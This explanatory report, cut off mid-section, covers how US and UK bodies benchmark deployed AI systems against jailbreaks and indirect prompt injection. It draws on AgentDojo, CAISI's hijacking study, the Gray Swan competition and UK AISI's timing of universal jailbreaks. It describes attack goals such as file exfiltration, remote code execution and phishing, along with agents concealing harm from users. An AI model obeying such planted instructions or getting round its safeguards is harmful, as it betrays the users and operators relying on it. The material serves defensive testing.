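# How public bodies test deployed AI systems against new attacks and misuse

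## What it means to test a deployed AI system against new threats

Companies and public agencies run AI systems that answer questions from the public, write software, and read and act on email. Some people attack these systems and others try to misuse them, and their methods change from month to month. A *threat benchmark* is a repeatable test of how an AI system performs against a defined set of attacks or misuse attempts. Public bodies use such tests to judge a system's *resilience*, or how far it keeps working safely under attack and how quickly it recovers once an attack succeeds. A perfect score is not a realistic standard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

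In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; formerly the US AI Safety Institute and, by October 2026, CAISSI) tests advanced models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Audit offices such as the GAO check how public bodies use AI and sometimes probe commercial systems themselves. Regulators can require developers to test their systems and to retest them after release. Agencies that run AI systems also need to test them, because they know their own mailboxes and case files better than any outside body does.

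### The model and the system around it

A *model*, in the narrow sense, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Users usually reach it through a *deployed system*, which combines a particular version of the model with the operator's standing instructions, safeguards against harmful use, tools such as a search engine, mailbox or database, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, the same model may be used in a chatbot that only answers questions about library opening hours and in an assistant with access to a mailbox. An attacker who deceives the chatbot gets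 a wrong or offensive answer, but one who deceives the assistant may obtain private files.

A test result therefore applies only to one version of a system on one date. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the details that outside evaluators should record, including the model version, the company that served it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on or off. (The network has ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.) Evaluators need to record the company because two providers can offer models with the same name but materially different capabilities, for instance after one of them has compressed the parameters to save computing costs. A provider may also change its configuration in ways that are hard to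 detect from the scores alone.

The date of a test matters even if the system does not change. Vassilev and colleagues write that evaluations measure vulnerability "at a particular moment in time", and someone may devise a new attack the following week. A claim that an assistant resists 98% of attacks means little unless the reader knows which version was tested, with which tools and safeguards, against which attacks, and when.

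### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Two kinds of benchmark are easily confused because both use dangerous requests. A *capability test* measures what harm a model could help with if it had no safeguards. For example, a tester might ask the model expert questions about hazardous laboratory work and mark the answers. In an early statement of its approach, the British AI Safety Institute described a more demanding version, which compares what bad actors could do using an advanced model with what they could do using existing tools such as internet search. A *safeguard test* measures whether the deployed system gives harmful help to someone who tries to get round its defences.

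Capability tests and safeguard tests treat refusals differently. If a model refuses to answer in a capability test, the tester learns nothing about what it knows, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators who want to find a model's upper limit may need to reword their prompts until refusals fall. A safeguard test measures the refusals themselves. Misuse becomes more of a concern as a model's capability score rises, and less of one as it refuses more harmful requests.

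Neither a capability test nor a safeguard test is enough on its own to establish the risk. A model with weak safeguards may be only a nuisance if it has little dangerous knowledge, while a very capable model could be a serious problem even if its safeguards fail only once in a thousand attempts. UK AISI runs both kinds of test, and in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* it argues that safeguards become crucial to safe deployment as capability advances. Threat benchmarks for deployed systems are mainly safeguard tests, because even a high capability score does not show whether the safeguards work.

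### Attacks, defences and scores

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse requests for malicious software. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates safeguards inside the system from access safeguards, such as identity checks, which keep dangerous users away from it, and from maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective over time. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers and blocks any it flags as harmful. For example, it may cut off a reply when it starts to give directions for making a poison. Classifiers add a layer of defence, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that these systems are themselves vulnerable to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

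A *jailbreak* is a way for a user to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a fraudulent letter, then write it when the user adds some text to the request. Some jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, but a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works across a wide range of them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this breadth as one measure of severity in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

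*Agent hijacking* is usually an attack on the user, unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out. An *agent* is software that uses a model to plan and carry out actions with tools. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in data it will read, so that it acts for the attacker. For example, a travel assistant might open a hotel's web page, follow an instruction planted there, and send the traveller's passport details to a stranger. Specialists also call this attack indirect prompt injection. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI traces the weakness to the way developers build current agents, which generally receive trusted instructions and outside material in one combined input, with no clear separation between the two.

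The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 12 of 100 planted instructions lead an assistant to leak a file, the rate is 12%. The chance that an attack eventually works can be higher, because a model can give different outputs to the same input and an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time then has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. This is only a guide, because real attempts may not be independent, but CAISI advises testers to count repeated attempts wherever an attacker could make them.

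A *static test* uses the same preset attacks on every system, as when an institute sends one published list of 300 jailbreaks to ten chatbots. In an *adaptive test*, the testers develop attacks against a particular system, as when a team spends a week learning which planted messages hijack one assistant and then measures how often they work. Adaptive tests rely on *red teaming*, in which skilled people or programs attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Static tests are cheaper and make systems easy to compare, but they can make a system look much safer than it is. In one exercise by CAISI, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

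A *held-out test* uses material that testers keep from developers, so that nobody can train a system on it. NIST does this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that runs models on unseen data in a closed environment. Its initial tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video events rather than attacks.

### Why a threat benchmark ages

Threat benchmarks lose their value for two separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

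Developers use benchmarks to find and fix weaknesses, and training a model to resist published attacks helps its users. But the model's next score on the same benchmark then mostly reflects that training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that systems trained on a test's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. Evaluators call a benchmark *saturated* once it no longer separates the high-scoring systems from one another. A vendor may truthfully report near-total resistance to an old list of jailbreaks, but that figure is very weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

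Attackers also invent new methods, so a benchmark would become outdated even if no developer ever looked at it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often appear very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks nobody had foreseen. They also cite theoretical work implying that attackers will not run out of new attacks. As long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some input exists that triggers it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it still leaves an opening. Finding that input may take more skill or effort than a would-be attacker has, though, and testing before release can help make it harder to find. UK AISI's safeguard principles call for developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, even those that were strong enough at release. The institute also lists the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the outside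 developments that can change what users get out of a model.

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, but a secret list drawn up in January still contains only attacks known in January. Adding new attacks keeps the list current but makes results harder to compare, since a system may score lower on this year's edition because it has weakened or only because the test has become harder. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to label each edition with a version number so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test behind it. A tester who has kept the old edition can also run it alongside the new one.

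### From report to retest

Suppose a city housing agency runs an AI assistant that reads tenants' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies. A clerk notices that the assistant summarised a message from an unknown sender and then sent a tenant's file to an outside address.

Staff who notice a problem with an AI system need somewhere to report it. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used chatbots in clinical work without any reporting mechanism specific to AI. The inspector general warned of risks to patient safety and a limited ability to monitor errors.

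If the housing agency does have a channel, its security staff first reproduce the attack. They build a copy of the assistant with the same model version, settings, tools and safeguards but with fictitious tenants, and give it the suspect message 20 times. It sends the file out 9 times, so the attack is repeatable. They also try the message on assistants that run on other models. The process CNAS proposes for the US government includes this step and a severity assessment, which covers how dangerous an attack's results are and how many people could repeat it. An attack that works on many systems and that an unskilled person could copy needs a faster and wider response.

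Next the staff turn one message into a test. They write 100 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's post, with a message that contains a planted instruction of the same class. A program checks whether any file leaves the agency. The staff give 70 of the scenarios to the engineers who will repair the assistant and withhold the other 30. The same reasoning applies to a repair as to capability tests, for which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests roughly this split. The Network counts failing to keep tuning material separate from final test material among the most common and consequential mistakes in those tests.

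In the first test, the attack hijacks the assistant in 41 of 100 attempts. The engineers add a classifier that screens incoming mail and rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. The staff then rerun the new attack, followed by 200 older attacks from their files and 150 harmless requests of the sort that tenants send every day. The results, which are invented for this example, show that the engineers have more work to do.

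| Test set | Before repair | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, 70 scenarios the engineers saw | 29 hijacks | 2 hijacks | 1 hijack |
| New attack, 30 held-out scenarios | 12 hijacks | 8 hijacks | 1 hijack |
| 200 older attacks | 6 successes | 17 successes | 5 successes |
| 150 harmless requests | 146 completed | 119 completed | 143 completed |

The held-out scenarios show that the engineers had fitted the classifier to their own 70 examples and done little to stop the wider class of attack, so the top row alone would give the false impression that the first repair had solved the problem. When they rewrote the instructions, they also removed a sentence that had been blocking an older attack. The classifier now also blocks tenants who ask in good faith for a copy of their file to be sent to a solicitor. CNAS notes that defenders who face powerful attacks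 often overcorrect in this way and block benign requests. Vassilev and colleagues want evaluators to measure robustness and performance together for every new defence, since improving one may worsen the other.

In the second repair, the engineers assume that some hijacks will always succeed, so they require a clerk's approval before the assistant can send files outside the agency. They also restore the lost sentence and loosen the classifier. The agency can make these changes itself because it controls the deployed system, but it would have had to wait for the model's developer to fix a flaw in the model. If the agency ran an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not update or withdraw every copy already in use.

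The agency records dates as well as scores, because the time between the clerk's report and a working repair is part of the assistant's resilience. It adds the 100 scenarios to its file of older attacks and reruns the whole file whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change. By then those scenarios are a static test, and the engineers have seen most of them. So the agency also hires a red team to try new attacks on the repaired assistant, and any attack that succeeds goes back to the security staff as a new report.

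## US government tests of agent hijacking

A housing agency can base hijacking scenarios on the email it receives, but CAISI, a government institute, tests models from many developers and needs a setting that suits all of them. It took one from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes simulated workplaces, built mainly at ETH Zurich, where testers give an AI agent ordinary jobs and try to hijack it.

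### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo has four environments. Workspace contains an email inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Slack imitates the messaging service of that name, Travel offers flights, hotels and restaurants, and Banking holds accounts and transactions. All the data are fictitious. Each environment has tools, which are functions the agent can call, for instance to send an email or make a payment.

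Every scenario combines two tasks. The *user task* is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The text carrying the injection task sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an incoming email. Debenedetti and colleagues pair each user task with every injection task in the same environment. In the first version, the Workspace environment had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, giving 240 scenarios, and the other three environments bring the total to 629.

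A program scores each run by checking what has changed in the environment, for example whether money has left the account. The designers didn't use a language model as the judge because a text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The program also records how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score. In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models scored better on security because they often failed at the attacker's task even when the planted text had worked on them.

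AgentDojo came with a few generic attacks, but its designers wanted others to add stronger ones. They considered a fixed set unsatisfactory because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack.

### What CAISI changed

CAISI published its study in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff first spent several days improving the benchmark, AgentDojo. They fixed bugs in the scenarios and connected it to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. They also removed some low-quality tasks, according to the federal data catalogue's entry for the modified software, *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Such repairs affect the results because a checking program that looks for a leaked file in the wrong folder, for example, will count every successful hijack as a failure.

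The staff then added injection tasks for three risks that the original had left out:

- *Remote code execution* means running a program of the attacker's choice on someone else's computer. CAISI gave the agent access to a simulated computer and made the attacker's goal the download and launch of a program from an untrusted address.
- *Database exfiltration* is the theft of data in bulk, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.
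- *Automated phishing* uses the agent to send deceptive messages. In CAISI's version, the agent emails everyone the user is due to meet, using their names and including a link that the attacker could control.

The agent often obeyed the planted instructions in all three areas. Testers would have learned little about these dangers from the original scenarios alone, because several of the original Workspace goals were as minor as sending a harmless email or deleting one file.

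ETH Zurich's version of AgentDojo has since added the exfiltration tasks and most of the bug fixes. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for an edition that runs on the British software, now lists 14 injection tasks for Workspace instead of 6. Pairing these with 40 user tasks gives 560 scenarios, so Workspace now makes up well over half of the benchmark, up from 38%. An agent that handles email worse than banking would get a worse overall score on the new edition even if the agent had not changed.

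### From 11% to 81%

For its main experiment, CAISI tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. At the time, it was one of the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo. It had improved a great deal on its predecessor, though that improvement was against attacks that were already known.

Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks against the model using a random sample of the Workspace user tasks, then tested them on other, held-out Workspace user tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

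The held-out tasks make the second figure more credible. With enough tries, a red team can usually find wording that happens to work alongside one particular request. Attackers rarely know what a user will ask the agent to do, so an attack is much more dangerous if it works alongside requests its author has never seen. CAISI also tried the new attacks in Travel, Slack and Banking, where they worked too. It concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target system.

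The 81% comes from skilled people who could test their ideas on the model as they worked, so it is a poor guide to how often a casual attacker would succeed. It does show that the 11% far understated how often a determined attacker could succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and its scores don't show how easily the agents people use in late 2026 can be hijacked.

### Why repeated attempts matter

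AgentDojo normally tries an attack once in each scenario. To measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker, CAISI tried each attack 25 times for five injection tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

That rise is large, but much smaller than the simple formula for repeated attempts predicts. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.57)^25, and the chance of failing every time would be less than one in a billion. Two tries would give a success rate of 82%, which is more than CAISI measured after 25.

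The formula goes wrong because 57% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 0% on one try, which average 57%. After 25 tries, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at the first four tasks but never at the fifth, so the average would be about 80%.

Other combinations would fit CAISI's figures too, and success rates could differ between user tasks as well as between injection tasks. But if the tries are independent, some scenarios must be very hard for the attacker. An average failure rate of 20% after 25 tries means that in at least one scenario the attack still fails at least 20% of the time, so its success rate there on a single try must be about 6% or less. Repeated tries help most with attacks that succeed occasionally.

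The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a later example of the same pattern. Very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so the formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but much too high for a hundred.

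An average also counts every hijack equally, however harmful it is. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because so much would be lost. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both severe and frequently successful. In the invented example above, suppose that the 95% task is the innocuous email. A developer who blocked only that email would cut the average from 57% to 38% without making the user much safer. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent therefore needs the success rate for each task and some judgement of the damage each would do.

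### A public competition

CAISI's first exercise used a small group of red teamers and one model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, later ran a public competition for the same kind of testing, with $40,000 in prizes, and CAISI and UK AISI helped to analyse the data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

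The scenarios covered agents that use business tools, agents that write software and agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A user who gets a normal-looking email summary has little reason to read the agent's log.

Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attempts succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The success rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability, as measured by a difficult science test, explained little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, and across all the models the correlation between score and hijacking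 rate was weak and not statistically significant.

These lower percentages are not directly comparable with CAISI's 81%. CAISI reported how often one finished attack worked across many tasks, whereas the competition's rate counts every attempt, including drafts that participants discarded while looking for an attack that worked. Attacks succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

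Dziemian and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to deceive the agent. The organisers also asked companies to switch off separate filters, so the results describe the models rather than the products people buy. Participants could move between models whenever they liked, so their effort was uneven across models.

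#### Attacks that carry over to weaker models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba and one of the easiest to hijack, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

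Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks are enough for a poorly defended model, but better training stops them from working. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Participants who reused a successful idea on several models may also have made attacks look more transferable than they are. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar barrier for automated attacks. Those optimised on small open models did not work on OpenAI's GPT-5.

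A benchmark built from attacks that worked on weak models will make strong models look safe, though such attacks are easy to collect. Attacks that have beaten the strongest model are scarce but much more useful, because they also test nearly every other model.

#### How competition data renew a benchmark

Competitions can provide recently successful attacks to replace old ones. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates and sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario to produce the set of 2,679 attacks. They published the test environment but kept most of the attack texts private. Developers who took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, while CAISI and UK AISI received everything. The organisers hope to repeat the exercise every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

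CAISI writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. It already tests particular models for hijacking, and one evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI also asked for case studies and examples of good practice in agent security, which may inform its evaluation methods.

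A large collection of attacks can be less varied than it looks. One participant in the competition submitted 63 nearly identical texts, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A program that deletes exact copies would keep all 63. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Testers who renew a benchmark therefore need to group similar attacks before counting them.

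### Where resistance stands in late 2026

The newest models resist known attacks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Anthropic now reports results on a benchmark it built with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, which contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark replaced an older test that Claude models had almost saturated. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures Anthropic published in July. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

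Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own model came first. It had also received the competition's attacks on its models. If the benchmark's attacks resemble those, part of the model's low score may reflect preparation.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol in an average of 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's own tests. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported in October that 97.13% of such attacks failed, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 20.0%, which comes from a different test and allows 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers in mid-2026 and found that they used different tests and units, and that Google had published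 no hijacking benchmark, so a buyer cannot use such figures to rank products.

Safeguards around the model reduce hijacking further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests of agents that browse the web, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and never in 129 scenarios with them. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 129 could still mean a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that recorded no successful attacks, and a later targeted attack by an independent researcher that worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. Known attacks now rarely hijack the best-defended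 agents, but a skilled attacker who studies a particular product can still succeed.

### Do static tests overstate security?

CAISI's result and Heaton's example each concern a single system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that add instructions to the agent's prompt had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an automated search for new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

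Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, not how much effort it would take. Few criminals would use that much computing power to attack one mailbox. In some cases the search also had access to a filter's confidence scores, which an outsider would not normally see. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *AutoDojo* that people often helped create these attacks, so other testers can neither reproduce them exactly nor run them at scale.

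AutoDojo is their attempt to remove that obstacle. A language model writes a planted text and revises it over six rounds, using only feedback on whether the hijack succeeded. The attacking model has no information about which defence is in place. Even with these limits, its attacks raised success rates against most of the defences that had stopped AgentDojo's standard attack. The table compares some of these results with those of the earlier studies. All come from AgentDojo scenarios.

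| System under attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | How the testers adapted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 11% | 81% | Human red team | CAISI |
| A Meta model trained to resist hijacking | 2% | 96% | Automated search, large budget | Nasr and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | Automated, six rounds | Ma and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with PIGuard | 0.0% | 4.6% | Automated, six rounds | Ma and colleagues |
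| GPT-4o mini with DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | Automated, six rounds | Ma and colleagues |

Static tests overstated security in every row, but by very different amounts. PIGuard let through no fixed attacks, yet its failure rate under adaptive attack ranged from 4.6% to 28.0%, depending on the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger attacker and a different set-up, and reached 71%. An adaptive score therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the system, and is hard to interpret if the report omits the attacker's budget and access.

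The defences that held up best in the AutoDojo study restrict what the agent may do, regardless of the planted text, much as the housing agency did when it required a clerk's approval before files could leave. Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed one of these defences, ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. Such defences can also reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. With DRIFT in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of them, down from 70.2%.

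The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2% of the time when the user left the agent to learn what to do from a document. People use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so a benchmark of precise requests will understate the danger.

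Fixed tests can also rank systems incorrectly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. The study mainly concerned jailbreaks. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits on single prompts to nearly 25% when attackers could adapt over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate under adaptive attack, at about 8%, which suggests that fixed tests can occasionally overstate a system's weakness.

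### The case for keeping static tests

Defenders of static tests can accept all this evidence and still value them because they are easy to repeat and apply the same conditions to every model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four AgentDojo environments under identical rules. A human red team would struggle to give 13 models equal attention, and the participants in Gray Swan's competition did not divide theirs equally among the models.

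This advantage disappears if testers compare models using different editions of the same benchmark. On AgentDojo's public leaderboard, the standard attack hijacked GPT-4o in 47.7% of scenarios. Inspect Evals reports 31.4% for the same model and attack in its own edition, which uses different software to run the agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two figures are much closer, at 7.3% and 8.5%.

A static test is also more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. If an agent can be hijacked by attacks that anyone can download, it is plainly not ready to read strangers' email, and there is no need to pay a red team to confirm this. If it passes, the tester has ruled out only those attacks. It makes sense to use static tests to reject weak systems and detect fixes that have stopped working, and to require adaptive tests before accepting a claim that a system is secure.

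Automation is making adaptive tests cheaper. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people still outperformed their search program, succeeding in all of a selected set of scenarios while the program succeeded in 69%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, had succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Gray Swan arena. Human participants had succeeded in only a small share of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). But OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, so a public body that wants a comparable attacker must build one or rely on weaker public tools such as AutoDojo.

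Public testers must also decide whether to publish their own attacks. Anyone can download CAISI's additions to AgentDojo, but the stronger attacks from the joint American and British work are not public, according to Inspect Evals. Publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on the test. But outsiders cannot rerun the experiment that produced the 81% figure without them, while anyone can check a score on the public attacks by paying for the computing time.

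## How long safeguards hold against the UK's testers

The outcome of an adaptive test depends on how hard the attackers work. UK AISI's red team measures that effort by recording how long its search for a universal jailbreak takes.

### Why UK AISI counts hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. By then, AISI's red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore not distinguish a system that could be broken with a well-known trick from one that took specialists a whole day to break.

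The time testers need to get past a model's safeguards gives a rough idea of who else could do it. Almost any user could misuse the model if a public jailbreak works within ten minutes, but far fewer people will manage it if experts need a day and a new technique. UK AISI expects a novice to need much longer than its own staff. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so others will probably offer the same capability later, perhaps without safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's leading models give governments and companies time to prepare for this, even if those safeguards eventually fail.

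The red team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies (2025) distinguishes them from getting a model to write something offensive once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for that family of models, makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, which can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If a project needed 50 answers and each required its own ten-minute jailbreak, the attacker would spend more than eight hours on jailbreaking. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would do that work only once.

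A jailbreak is also of little use if it makes the model less competent. UK AISI looks for strong universal jailbreaks, which extract prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. OpenAI ran a similar check on its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded 83.6% of the time without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best jailbreak OpenAI's automated search found.

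The hours testers spend measure only how long it takes to find an attack. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took a week to develop, other people may be able to copy it in minutes. A long search is therefore much more reassuring if the developer also notices new jailbreaks and fixes them quickly.

### Who tests, and what they can see

UK AISI works with leading AI companies under voluntary arrangements. Its red teamers pose as attackers and try to obtain answers that the companies' policies forbid. For Claude Fable 5, they combined manual and automated methods, and cybersecurity experts also tested the model.

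The testers often know more than a real attacker would. OpenAI gave them what it calls grey-box access to GPT-5.6, which let them see some of the system's inner workings. They had the exact wording of the policy and could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for harmful content. They also learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker has to guess why an attempt failed and may lose their account in the process, because OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that show signs of misuse.

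An equally skilled outsider would probably need more time than UK AISI's testers. But there are many outsiders, and they can take months, while the institute often has only a short period before a release. The institute's results are useful as estimates of how long a few well-informed experts need to break a safeguard, but they don't predict when the first criminal will succeed.

How long safeguards hold also depends heavily on the type of misuse. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. UK AISI explains that developers may design a monitoring model for only one category of misuse, which leaves the others less protected. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, because the safeguard affects fewer honest users. In some cases, systems answered prohibited requests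 without a jailbreak.

Times also differ between companies. Davies says testers might need about 30 minutes to break the safeguards on one provider's latest models and five hours on another's. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect, since anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors. Averaging these times across the whole industry would make little sense.

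### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares safeguards against biological misuse in two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier system. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI reports this as about a 40-fold increase in time.

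Several companies had added defences during this period, including new safety training and real-time monitoring of conversations. They had also worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

The ratio depends partly on which work the testers timed. The 10 minutes cover finding and applying a public attack but not the time its inventor spent developing it. Without that public attack, the earlier system would have taken longer to break and the ratio would have been smaller. But the improvement was real, because the testers would hardly have spent seven hours developing a new jailbreak if a public one had worked on the later system.

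The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended categories, so it does not show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months. The test recorded whether the models complied with harmful requests, but UK AISI cautions that compliance alone does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

### Capability gives little protection

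Some researchers once hoped that more intelligent models would be harder to jailbreak because they would recognise what an attacker was trying to do. UK AISI tested this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, with the average success rate of attacks that people developed in the competition.

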